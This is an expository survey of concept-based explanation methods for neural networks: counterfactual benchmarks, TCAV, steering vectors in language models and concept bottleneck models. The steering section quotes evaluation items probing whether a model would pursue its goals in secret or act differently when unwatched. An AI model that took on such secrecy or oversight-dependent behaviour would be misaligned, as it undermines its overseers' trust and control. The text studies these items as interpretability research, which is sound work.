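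Gat and colleagues tried two ways of getting such texts. The first was to prompt a large language model to change one concept and keep fixed any others that might distort the comparison. The second was an improved form of matching, in which a trained model picks out existing reviews that make good substitutes. On CEBaB, the language model's rewrites gave the best explanations, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Both methods improved when the researchers averaged over several counterfactuals for each text, presumably because accidental differences between diners' reviews partly cancel out.

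### A nurse called James

Human editors decide for themselves what else should change along with a concept. Toker, Calderon and colleagues wanted a reference that did not depend on such decisions, so in January 2026 they published *LIBERTy*, three collections of texts generated from explicit causal models. The collections are used to predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from descriptions of symptoms, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

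Each causal model is a list of equations. In the interviews, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender, race and some random noise:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

The software limits the result to the range from 0 to 3. Once every concept has a value, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the interview. It also receives a template and a few facts about an invented person, to make the texts more varied.

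One of the published examples is an interview with James, a male nurse in the psychiatric department. The codes are 1 for male, 0 for his race and 2 for his department. Suppose his noise value was 0.8. The sum is then 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. To create the counterfactual, the software sets gender to 0 and keeps the noise, the template and the invented facts. The sum is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the interview again with a woman who works in intensive care, as in the published counterfactual.

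The individual effect of gender on the model's prediction therefore includes the effect of the new department. GPT-4o always picks the most likely next word, so the effect does not include random variation in wording.

The texts average over 300 words, far longer than the reviews in the toy example. Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in the text, but only 85% in the job applications. A model can't respond to a value that is missing from the text, so the measured effects for job applications are probably somewhat less reliable.

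Toker and colleagues scored the methods on two metrics. The error distance is the mean of the three distances from CEBaB, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness, which they adapted to single texts, compares two possible changes to the same text and measures how often the method correctly identifies which change raises each output class's probability more.

Suppose a change of gender would raise the probability of physical violence by 0.3 and a change of age would raise it by 0.1. Estimates of 3 and 1, which are ten times too large, get a perfect score for order. So do estimates of −0.1 and −0.3, which have the wrong sign. As with the ranking of tissue images by contrast, a method can score perfectly on this measure and still get the direction of the response wrong.

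### The best method and its near twin

The table shows averages over all three collections and five models, except for LEACE, a method that erases a concept from the activations. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE on only three models and only on the diseases, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 |
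| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method fine-tunes a language model called DeBERTa on the same prediction task, then finds the three texts that have the new concept value and are closest to the original in DeBERTa's activations. Given two possible changes to a text, someone using this method could tell about three times out of four which one raises a given class's probability more.

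Even that figure may overstate how well the method works. One of the five models tested was itself a DeBERTa fine-tuned for the task, so the matching used something close to a copy of the model it was supposed to explain. For this model, the error distance was 0.16 and the order-faithfulness was 0.88. For GPT-4o, which had no task-specific training, they were 0.48 and 0.70, hardly better than matching on predicted concept probabilities (0.52 and 0.68).

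Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP, with TCAV's concept directions, only as a class-level method for ranking concepts by overall importance, because both techniques mainly describe a dataset as a whole. ConceptSHAP put 44% of pairs in the right order for violence, 33% for diseases and 45% for job applications, where guessing would give about 50%. The best matching method got 86%, 88% and 78%. On this evidence, ConceptSHAP was wrong even about the class as a whole, so the step from a class to a single text was not its only problem.

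Toker and colleagues also list the three most important concepts according to each of four methods, for one model per collection. Every method missed a truly important concept at least once. For Qwen-2.5, a small language model that predicted violence, the true top three were gender, department and age. The best matching method listed seniority instead of department, and ConceptSHAP found only gender. The matching method named all three of the most important symptoms for the disease model, but for GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants it listed age instead of race, an error that would matter to an auditor looking for discrimination.

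### Good imitations of an editor

The language model's rewrites were the best explanations on CEBaB and among the worst on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think this is because the tests use different references as the truth. In CEBaB, the reference is a short review that a person has edited to change one concept. A language model given the same instructions makes a similar edit, so the model being explained produces similar outputs for both versions. A high score could therefore mean that the language model is good at imitating human editors.

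In LIBERTy, the reference comes from the equations. A language model asked to turn James into a woman will probably change the name and pronouns but may well leave her in the psychiatric department, because it has no access to the equation that moves her to intensive care. Matching has an advantage here because its substitutes are texts from the same source, where women work in the departments that the equations assigned them.

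This explanation is plausible, but Toker and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by holding the department fixed and measuring the effects again. They tried four prompts on the job applications and chose one that told the language model which concepts could change as a result of the edit. In their results, another prompt did slightly better (0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the chosen prompt), but not by enough to change the ranking.

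LIBERTy's choice of counterfactual is also open to question. An applicant who suspects bias may want to know what the model would have output for the same CV with a man's name on it. For that purpose, the correct counterfactual is the minimal edit, not a version in which the education and work experience also change. Toker and colleagues reply that the equations don't have to match the real world, because the aim is to compare methods against a precisely defined intervention. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that the individual effect of a concept has no single value until someone decides which other concepts may change with it.

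### Grey hair and arched eyebrows

Class-level statements can describe changes in the model's answer directly, rather than slopes or average changes. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (December 2025) proposed the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that the model would have given a different answer if a concept had had a different value. They combine a causal model of the concepts with an image generator, and calculate the probability for one image or average it over a group.

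Bjøru and colleagues tried this on classifiers of celebrity photographs. One classifier judged whether a face is attractive. Among women it had called unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995, which implies that more arched eyebrows would push nearly all of them towards "attractive". But when the generator gave arched eyebrows to young women in this group, the classifier's answer changed for only 3.4% of them. Removing arched eyebrows from those who had them changed the answer for 8.5%. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that the TCAV score reflects other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows in the photographs.

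Another classifier labelled people in photographs as young or old. Making the hair grey changed the label from "young" to "old" for 32% of the people it had labelled young, so guessing "no change" for each of them would be right 68% of the time. The label changed for 58% of the men and 18% of the women, so knowing the person's gender improves the prediction. Guessing "change" for men and "no change" for women would be right about 74% of the time. Bjøru and colleagues show two of the faces, a man's and a woman's, and grey hair changes the label only for the man.

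The exact percentages are less certain than they look. The generated pictures with grey hair are of poorer quality, which may itself have influenced the classifier, and the causal links between concepts came partly from a language model.

Bjøru and colleagues' framework also makes explicit the choice that CEBaB leaves to its editors. They asked how the classifier would label one young woman if she were old. When the generator aged her face without adding grey hair or glasses, the label was still "young". When it also added either one, the label changed to "old". Their causal model accounts for the chance that she would have grey hair or glasses if she were old, and it gives a 12% probability that the label would change. That probability would be zero if the concepts did not influence each other.

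### Knowing the average exactly

Suppose an analyst knows for certain that better food raises BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and wants to predict its effect on one review. From the average alone, the analyst cannot be sure that the review's rating will rise. A rating can rise by at most four stars, so if a share p of the reviews go up, the average can be at most 4 × p. An average of 1.90 therefore guarantees only that the rating rises for at least 47.5% of the reviews. For noise, with an average of 0.75, the guaranteed share is 19%. The real shares are probably much higher, but the analyst would need the individual effects to find out.

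The average effect of a concept can differ from its effect on every individual input. When Abraham and colleagues reduced people's ratings to "positive" or "negative", better service had an average effect of 0.25, but each rating could only stay the same or change by 1. If better service never turned a positive rating negative, a quarter of the reviews switched from negative to positive and the rest stayed the same.

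With BERT reduced to two ratings, applying CONEXP's one average to every text gave a combined error of 0.51. TCAV's estimates were near zero and had an error of 0.31, so predicting no change for every edit would have been better than using CONEXP. CONEXP did badly partly because its averages come from existing reviews and mix the effect of food with that of service. But even a correct average would be a poor estimate if most edits change nothing and a few reverse the rating.

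It helps to also report the model's sensitivity to the concept, which Toker and colleagues calculate by averaging the absolute values of the individual effects. This keeps opposite effects on different texts from cancelling out, so a reader would know that the concept matters, though not in which direction it changes the output for a given text.

As with the zebra photographs, predicting the output also requires the starting point, which here is the model's current rating, and even that may not be enough. In the invented table of lobster reviews, changing the lobster from terrible to excellent raises the rating by exactly two stars on average. Two of the reviews get one star when the lobster is terrible, so adding the average predicts three stars for both. When the lobster is excellent, one of them still gets one star and the other gets five.

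## Concept directions added to language models: an average effect and its exceptions

Researchers can also change a language model's activations instead of its input text. While the model answers a question, they add a direction that represents a concept, such as honesty or a wish for power, and check whether the answer shows more of that concept. On average it usually does, but on many inputs the same direction has the opposite effect.

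### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations of one layer to change what the model writes. Contrastive Activation Addition, a common way to make a steering vector, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer.

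One of the questions in Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, asks whether the model would say that it can reach its goals better by working in secret. The options are "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The researcher runs the model on this prompt twice, once with B filled in, which matches the behaviour of interest, and once with A, and records the activations at the answer. The steering vector v is the mean difference over n such pairs:

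v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, other answer)]

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so most of what is specific to the question cancels out. The researcher also randomises which letter matches the behaviour, so that v does not simply represent the letter "B". To steer the model on a new question, the researcher adds λ × v to the activations, where λ is the steering strength. The vector v closely resembles the version of a CAV that Pahde and colleagues computed from a difference of means.

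If later layers did not use this direction, adding it would not change the answers. Researchers therefore conclude that the model responds to the concept when adding the direction makes the behaviour more likely on new questions and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely. This is stronger evidence than a derivative because the step is large, as in RCAV, and the researcher measures the effect on the model's actual output.

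Tan and colleagues connect this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as the same direction throughout its activation space. Steering can test this hypothesis if the researcher checks individual inputs as well as the mean, but a derivative can't, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough distance.

Anyone steering a model must also choose a strength, meaning how far to move along the concept direction, and a result at one strength may not hold at another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering on models in ordinary chat with its effect on the same models working as agents, which use tools over several steps. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in the agent at one strength and larger in chat at another.

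### Forty behaviours, one slope per question

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the effect of steering varies from input to input. They studied Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from a collection written by a language model to test for traits such as narcissism or openness. They built each steering vector from 40% of a set, chose settings on 10% and tested on the other 50%.

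Their measure starts from the logit difference:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

The model is more likely to give the matching answer than the other one when m is positive. Tan and colleagues calculate m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. They call its slope the steerability. For example, if m is −3 at strength −1, −1 at strength 0 (no steering) and 1 at strength 1, the steerability is 2. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour, and the input is "anti-steerable", or reversed.

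The slope for a whole dataset is the mean of the slopes for its inputs, because every input is tested at the same strengths. It therefore hides variation between inputs, as the average effect of an edit to restaurant reviews does. For every behaviour, the slopes for individual inputs varied widely, and some were negative. In several datasets, nearly half were negative. Most slopes lay around a high value in a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, but they formed two separate clusters in one about preferring short-term rewards.

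Part of the explanation is how the questions present the answers. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was A and others when it was B. In sets with yes-or-no answers, "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". As an invented example, suppose the matching answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest. A vector raises m by 0.5 on every question because of the trait, but it also raises m by 2 when the matching answer is "Yes" and lowers it by 2 when the matching answer is "No". The total change is +2.5 for the "Yes" questions and −1.5 for the "No" questions. The mean change is +0.5, so a researcher who saw only the mean would report a modest success, even though the vector lowered m on half the questions.

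Tan and colleagues had already balanced letters and wording when they built the vectors, so balancing does not solve the problem. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter does not help either, because that preference changes where m starts but not how steeply it rises. Letter and wording explained much of the variation in slopes for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

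The averages are much more regular. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. In Llama, the order also stayed much the same (0.89) when Tan and colleagues added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the test prompts. How well a behaviour steers on average therefore helps to predict the average for another model or prompt, even where it is little help in predicting the effect on one question.

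### Seven ways to build the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether poorly chosen training prompts had caused the reversals. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, they built vectors from seven types of prompt, which used a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the question sets, with 250 training samples and 500 test samples for each pairing of question set and prompt type. They measured the change in m between no steering and steering at a strength of 1.

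Averaged over all the datasets, steering raised m with every prompt type, but it lowered m on 29% to 43% of the samples, depending on the prompt type. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives figures for the best and worst datasets. The ranges in the table are across prompt types.

| Datasets | Mean change in m | Reversed samples |
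|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29–43% |
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

Someone who knows only that steering works on average, and so predicts that m will rise for every sample, will be right 57% to 71% of the time, or 77.5% to 90.5% for the six best datasets. The share of reversed samples in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%, so the same prediction can be almost always right for one behaviour and no better than chance for another.

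Noise in the vectors is unlikely to explain why adding them has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Braun and colleagues found that two vectors built from different samples of the same dataset, with at least 200 samples each, had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The direction is therefore stable, whereas a CAV can change with the choice of random pictures.

### A positive mean with 40% reversals

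A reversal means only that m fell. The fall can be tiny, and the model may still give the same answer. The invented example below shows m before and after steering for five questions.

| Question | m without steering | m with steering | Change | Matching answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | +3 | No, then yes |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | +2 | No both times |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 | Yes both times |
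| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Yes, then no |
| 5 | −2 | −3 | −1 | No both times |

The mean change is (3 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 1) / 5 = +1, although the effect is reversed on two of the five questions (40%). The mean is positive because the rises are larger than the falls.

The model also gives the matching answer to two questions before steering and two afterwards, because its answers to questions 1 and 4 change in opposite directions. The mean change in m can therefore be positive even if the model doesn't show the behaviour more often.

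### Which datasets steer reliably

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training activations help predict, before any steering, how reliable a vector will be.

The first is how similar the individual differences are. Each training pair has its own difference between matching and non-matching activations, and the steering vector is the mean of these differences. Suppose one dataset has two pairs, with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has two pairs with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both means are (1, 0). In the first dataset, each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the mean, so the vector represents both pairs well. In the second, the similarity is only 0.32, because the differences point in mostly opposite directions and largely cancel out.

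Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement was associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals. Cancellation also makes the steering vector shorter than the individual differences it is computed from. In Braun's thesis, these differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

The other property is how clearly the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two group means and calculate

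d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group on that line. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.4, d′ is 5. With normal distributions, fewer than 1% of the activations then lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2 and about 16% are on the wrong side. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

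Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, looked for a similar relationship across 50 behaviours and found none. The size of the difference between positive and negative activations explained 0.2% of the variation in how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait. The two results may be compatible. Bas and Novak measured the distance between the groups without dividing it by the spread, and in the example above the same distance gives a d′ of 5 or 2, depending on the spread. They also scored how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait, which depends partly on how strongly the model expressed it without steering.

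Braun and colleagues tested only one model, on multiple-choice questions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for better predictors and also considers the geometric shape of the two groups. All of these predictors are properties of a training set. They help a researcher decide whether to trust a vector for a behaviour, but they give the same prediction for every question in the set.

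### Predicting the response of one input

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar inputs respond alike to steering. They used 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, with free-form answers instead of multiple choice. They gave each test question its own difference vector by comparing the model's activations for the plain question with those for the same question plus an instruction to express the concept. They then steered the model with increasing strength and recorded when the concept first appeared in its answer.

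For each pair of questions, Gao and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors with the gap between the two strengths. If similar inputs responded similarly to steering, more similar pairs would have smaller gaps, and the correlation would be clearly negative. It was −0.034 for Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, and 0.019 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Neither differs significantly from zero. The results show no sign of a general relationship, although pooling the pairs from all the concepts could hide one that holds for some of them.

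Gao and colleagues explain this by noting that activations with d dimensions have room for at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose there are two dimensions and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could be one unit of each of the first two concepts or one unit of the third, so two inputs can have the same difference vector but a different mix of concepts. They prove that, under their assumptions, the same steering vector can promote the target concept in one input and suppress it in the other.

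They conclude that steerability can be measured in aggregate but is hard to predict for a single input. The proof is narrower, since it rules out reliable prediction only from the steering vector and the input's difference vector alone. Other information about the input might still help.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations early in an answer can help predict whether steering will succeed. The researchers generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). To predict the label, the researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens, run the same tokens through the model without steering, and give a classifier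 a comparison of the two sets of activations.

They report the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. For vectors made from a difference of means, the average was about 0.8 on new combinations of prompts and known concepts, and about 0.72 on concepts the classifier had never seen. Over-steering was the easiest outcome to recognise. Depending on the model and the type of vector, the classifier mistook 20% to 37% of the successes for under-steering.

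These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because Fan and colleagues look at the activations after steering has begun. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the strength of the steering, which it receives as an input, because whatever the question, very weak steering rarely introduces the concept and very strong steering often ruins the answer. The labels have no category for reversals, so an answer that moved away from the concept counts as under-steered, like one that did not move.

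*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) examined steering failures, in which the model's most likely next token was not the target. In 30% to 90% of these failures, depending on the type of task, the prompt's activation lay on the negative side of the steering direction. Billa takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. Using this as a warning sign would also require knowing how often successful prompts lie on the negative side, since prompts on that side have the most room to move towards the concept.

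In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), researchers steer a model, run its finished answer through the model again without steering, and project the activations onto the line between the two group means. For behaviours with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10 in training, the side they fell on showed whether the answer matched the behaviour, but this did not work for behaviours with a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5. The method can check single answers without a human label, but only after the model has generated them.

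### A poor direction or an uneven response?

On a reversed input, the model may respond to the concept differently than it does on other inputs, so that more of the concept makes the behaviour less likely. It is also possible that the model responds to the concept in the same way on every input, but the steering vector points the wrong way for that one.

Braun's comparison of prompt types gives some support to the second explanation. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Largely the same datasets were easy to steer whichever vector was used, often with correlations above 0.8. Which questions within a dataset responded well varied much more between vectors, and some of those correlations were negative. A question that responds in the opposite direction to one vector may therefore respond as intended to another.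 The reversal would then depend on the choice of vector, not only on how the model treats the concept in that question.

Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours. Steering adds the same vector to every input, which can't work well if the change from non-matching to matching activations has a different direction for each input. He notes that his evidence is correlational. Consistent directions of change and successful steering could both result from something else, such as the model having a coherent representation of the behaviour.

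In the less steerable datasets, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering direction, but Braun used another linear method to find a direction that separated them completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that the steering vector misses it, because he fitted the direction to the same 1,000 activations on which he checked it. This model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough to separate almost any two groups of that size, even with randomly assigned labels.

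An uneven response to the concept explains other results at least as well as imprecise vectors do. No prompt type was consistently more reliable than the others, although clearer instructions and worked examples should have produced better vectors if the vectors were simply imprecise. Tan and colleagues suggest that what people regard as one behaviour may be several separate behaviours for the model. For instance, a model might treat short-term rewards differently in questions about money and questions about health. It could then respond consistently to each of these narrower concepts without responding uniformly to the broader one that the researcher named.

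Gao and colleagues gradually removed the part of the steering vector that did not lie along the input's own difference vector. The answers stayed coherent at higher strengths, but the concept also needed more strength to appear. The removed part had therefore been helping to bring the concept out, at least on average, so an input's own direction is not simply a better version of the steering vector.

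Changing the concept in the text would be a more direct test. Tan and colleagues have suitable sentences for their prompts, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." A researcher could add one to each question on which the vector had the reverse of its intended effect, then measure m again. If m rose on nearly all of them, the vector would be the more likely cause of the reversals. If it fell on many, the model's response to the concept would itself vary between questions. Even a rise would need careful interpretation, because the model might treat such a sentence as an instruction to give a particular answer.

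## Models that must decide through named concepts

Researchers fit a CAV or a steering vector to a model that is already trained, so the fitted direction may miss some of how the model computes its output. A concept bottleneck model reduces this risk because it first converts the input into a short list of concept values and then computes the class from those values alone. Anyone who knows an input's concept values and the rule that turns them into a class can work out the model's answer exactly.

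### From concept values to a class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They write the model as

output = f(g(x))

where g turns an input x into concept values and f turns those values into the output. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. To train them, the researchers need a label for every concept as well as for the class.

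In the simplest case, f is a weighted sum. Suppose a model has two concepts, stripes and a long mane, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class "zebra". A photograph has a value of 0.9 for stripes and 0.3 for a long mane. If the bias is zero, the zebra score is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.5

As in the example of the rhinoceros and its horn, the weights are the class-level explanation, and each weight multiplied by its concept's value is that concept's contribution on this input. To get the output, we need to add up every concept's contribution and the bias, and calculate the same sum for every other class.

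| Class | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of mane | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −1 × 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Horse | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |

The output is "zebra", though a bias of 2 for "horse" would change it to "horse".

This model also makes it easy to predict how the score responds to a concept value. Raising the stripes value by 0.1 always raises the zebra score by 0.2. But a change to the picture may alter several values at once. If painting on stripes raises the stripes value from 0.5 to 0.9, the zebra score should rise by 0.8 if no other value changes. If the mane value also rises, from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises by only 0.6. Koh and colleagues stress that they study changes to the concept values inside the model, not to the concept in the world.

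The rule doesn't have to be linear. In the knee model, f is a small three-layer network, so no concept has a fixed weight, but an observer can still run f on the ten concept values.

The observer needs those concept values, which come from running g on the input. Someone who has only the photograph has to judge the concepts by eye. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong, or roughly 4 of the 112 per photograph, so even a person who labelled every concept correctly would usually have a slightly different list from the model's.

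### Fitting a bottleneck to an existing model

Most datasets have no concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) get around this by building the bottleneck from CAVs, which need only a set of example pictures for each concept. For an input with activations a, the value of a concept with CAV v is

(a · v) / (v · v)

They then train a linear classifier on these values, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They also try a hybrid version, which adds a second classifier that uses the original activations directly.

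| Images | Original model | Post-hoc bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of object) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of object) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds (200 species) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

The post-hoc bottleneck is a new classifier on top of the old network's lower layers, so its weights explain the new classifier's answers, not the original network's. On CIFAR-100, the two models' accuracies differ by 18 percentage points, so they must give different answers for at least 18% of the images. For the bird photographs, the minimum is 2.4%, but the real figure could be much higher because two classifiers with similar accuracy can make mistakes on different photographs.

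### How much a set of concepts captures

If the original model is the one that needs explaining, an analyst can ask how much of its performance the concepts recover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness and define it as

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the model's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone. Estimating A_concepts involves training a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then running the original model's upper layers on those activations.

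The measure applies to a set of concepts, and one missing concept can make the rest useless. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise, where each concept is present half the time. If there are three concepts and the first two are present, the output is 1 with the third and 0 without it. Completeness is therefore 0 for any two of the concepts and 1 for all three together.

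High completeness supports a prediction of the output because a complete set of concept scores determines what the output is before any concept changes. High sensitivity to one concept does not support such a prediction, since it leaves out that starting point. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions.

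For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The model was 90% accurate and guessing would give 50%, so the concept scores gave an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%.

Even so, the model and the reconstruction may disagree more often than a reader would expect from the score of 0.97, because the definition compares each with the true labels and not with each other. The model is wrong on 10% of reviews and the reconstruction on 11.2%. If the reconstruction repeats all the model's mistakes, the two disagree on 1.2% of reviews, or 150 of the 12,500 in the test set. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 21.2%, or 2,650 reviews. An analyst who wants to predict the model's outputs should measure agreement with the model directly.

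An average also doesn't show where the disagreements are. They might be spread evenly over all reviews or concentrated in one kind, such as sarcastic reviews. If they are concentrated, the concept scores would be a poor guide to reviews of that kind.

A person also could not easily use these four concepts to make the prediction, because each concept has a separate score for every stretch of ten words and the network that takes the scores as input has 500 hidden units. The 0.97 shows that the scores contain the necessary information, which is a weaker result than finding a short rule that a person could apply.

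### Right answers from wrongly named values

High completeness doesn't require meaningful concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and an analyst defines one "concept" as a + b and another as a − b. Half their sum is a and half their difference is b, so the two concepts together have a completeness of 1, whatever the analyst names them. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this happens in practice. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks built from random directions were almost as accurate as bottlenecks of the same size built from named concepts.

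They then tested whether the concept values match their names, using drawings of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. There are 36 classes, so guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. Each model had learned a rule for turning concept values into a class, and they compared this rule with the correct one, under which "red", "striped" and "square" make a red striped square.

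| Source of the concept examples or labels | Correct concept values | Accuracy, learned rule | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the same kind | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

(CLIP and Grounding DINO are models that match images with text.)

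With the concepts learned from abstract patterns, someone who read the values by name would predict the model's output for about one drawing in five, but could predict it every time by putting the same values into the learned rule. The rule compensates for errors in the values, so the calculation remains exact even when the value named "striped" no longer indicates whether a drawing is striped.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they mostly cancel out in training. Consistent errors, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, don't cancel out. For concepts learned from other pictures, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell those pictures from the ones in the task. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse the concept values were, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the task.

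### Tail colour without the tail

A concept value can be correct and still depend on the wrong part of the picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ask in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* whether a concept's value depends only on the region that shows the concept. They use three measures:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept's value that an attacker can cause by altering only pixels outside its region.
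- Locality intervention is the largest difference in value between two real inputs that have the same true label for the concept.
- Locality masking compares the effect of blacking out the concept's own region with the effect of blacking out another concept's region.

On simple drawings of triangles and squares, where the shape in one place gives no information about the shape in another, every model predicted all the concepts correctly, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for seven-layer models. These figures measure the worst case, which might never occur with ordinary photographs.

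The masking results for birds are more relevant to everyday use. Blacking out a body part changed the values of that part's concepts by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the researchers covered the tail. Someone who expected the tail colour value to depend on the tail would mispredict how the model responds to a change in the picture.

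The labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even when its wings are out of sight. A model can predict such labels well by recognising the species first and then filling in its attributes, which is the reverse of the order the bottleneck seems to show.

Correlated concepts encourage the same shortcut. If every red fruit in the training data is a cherry, a model can't tell "red" from "round". Raman and colleagues prove a bound for the general case. Suppose s cues from other, known concepts each indicate the value of a concept with an error of at most α, and each cue occurs in at least a share β of inputs. A predictor that never looks at the concept itself can then have an error no larger than

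α + (1 − β)^s

With ten cues that are each 95% reliable and each occur in 30% of birds, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 0.08. The second term is the probability that none of the cues occurs, assuming they occur independently. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the right features.

More varied training data helped. When the data included half of the available combinations of concepts, locality intervention fell to 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for the birds. Changes to the training procedure helped less. Adversarial training, which adds altered images, left the locality leakage between 0.6 and 0.9, and strong penalties on large weights lowered it to 0.5 but reduced accuracy.

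Raman and colleagues see more promise in newer designs that represent each concept by a list of numbers. One of these, ProbCBM, reduced the leakage on the drawings from 1.0 to 0.64. But ProbCBM did worse than the ordinary model in their own masking tests, where blacking out an unrelated shape changed a concept's value by 0.33 in ProbCBM and 0.05 in the ordinary model.

### More in a value than its name

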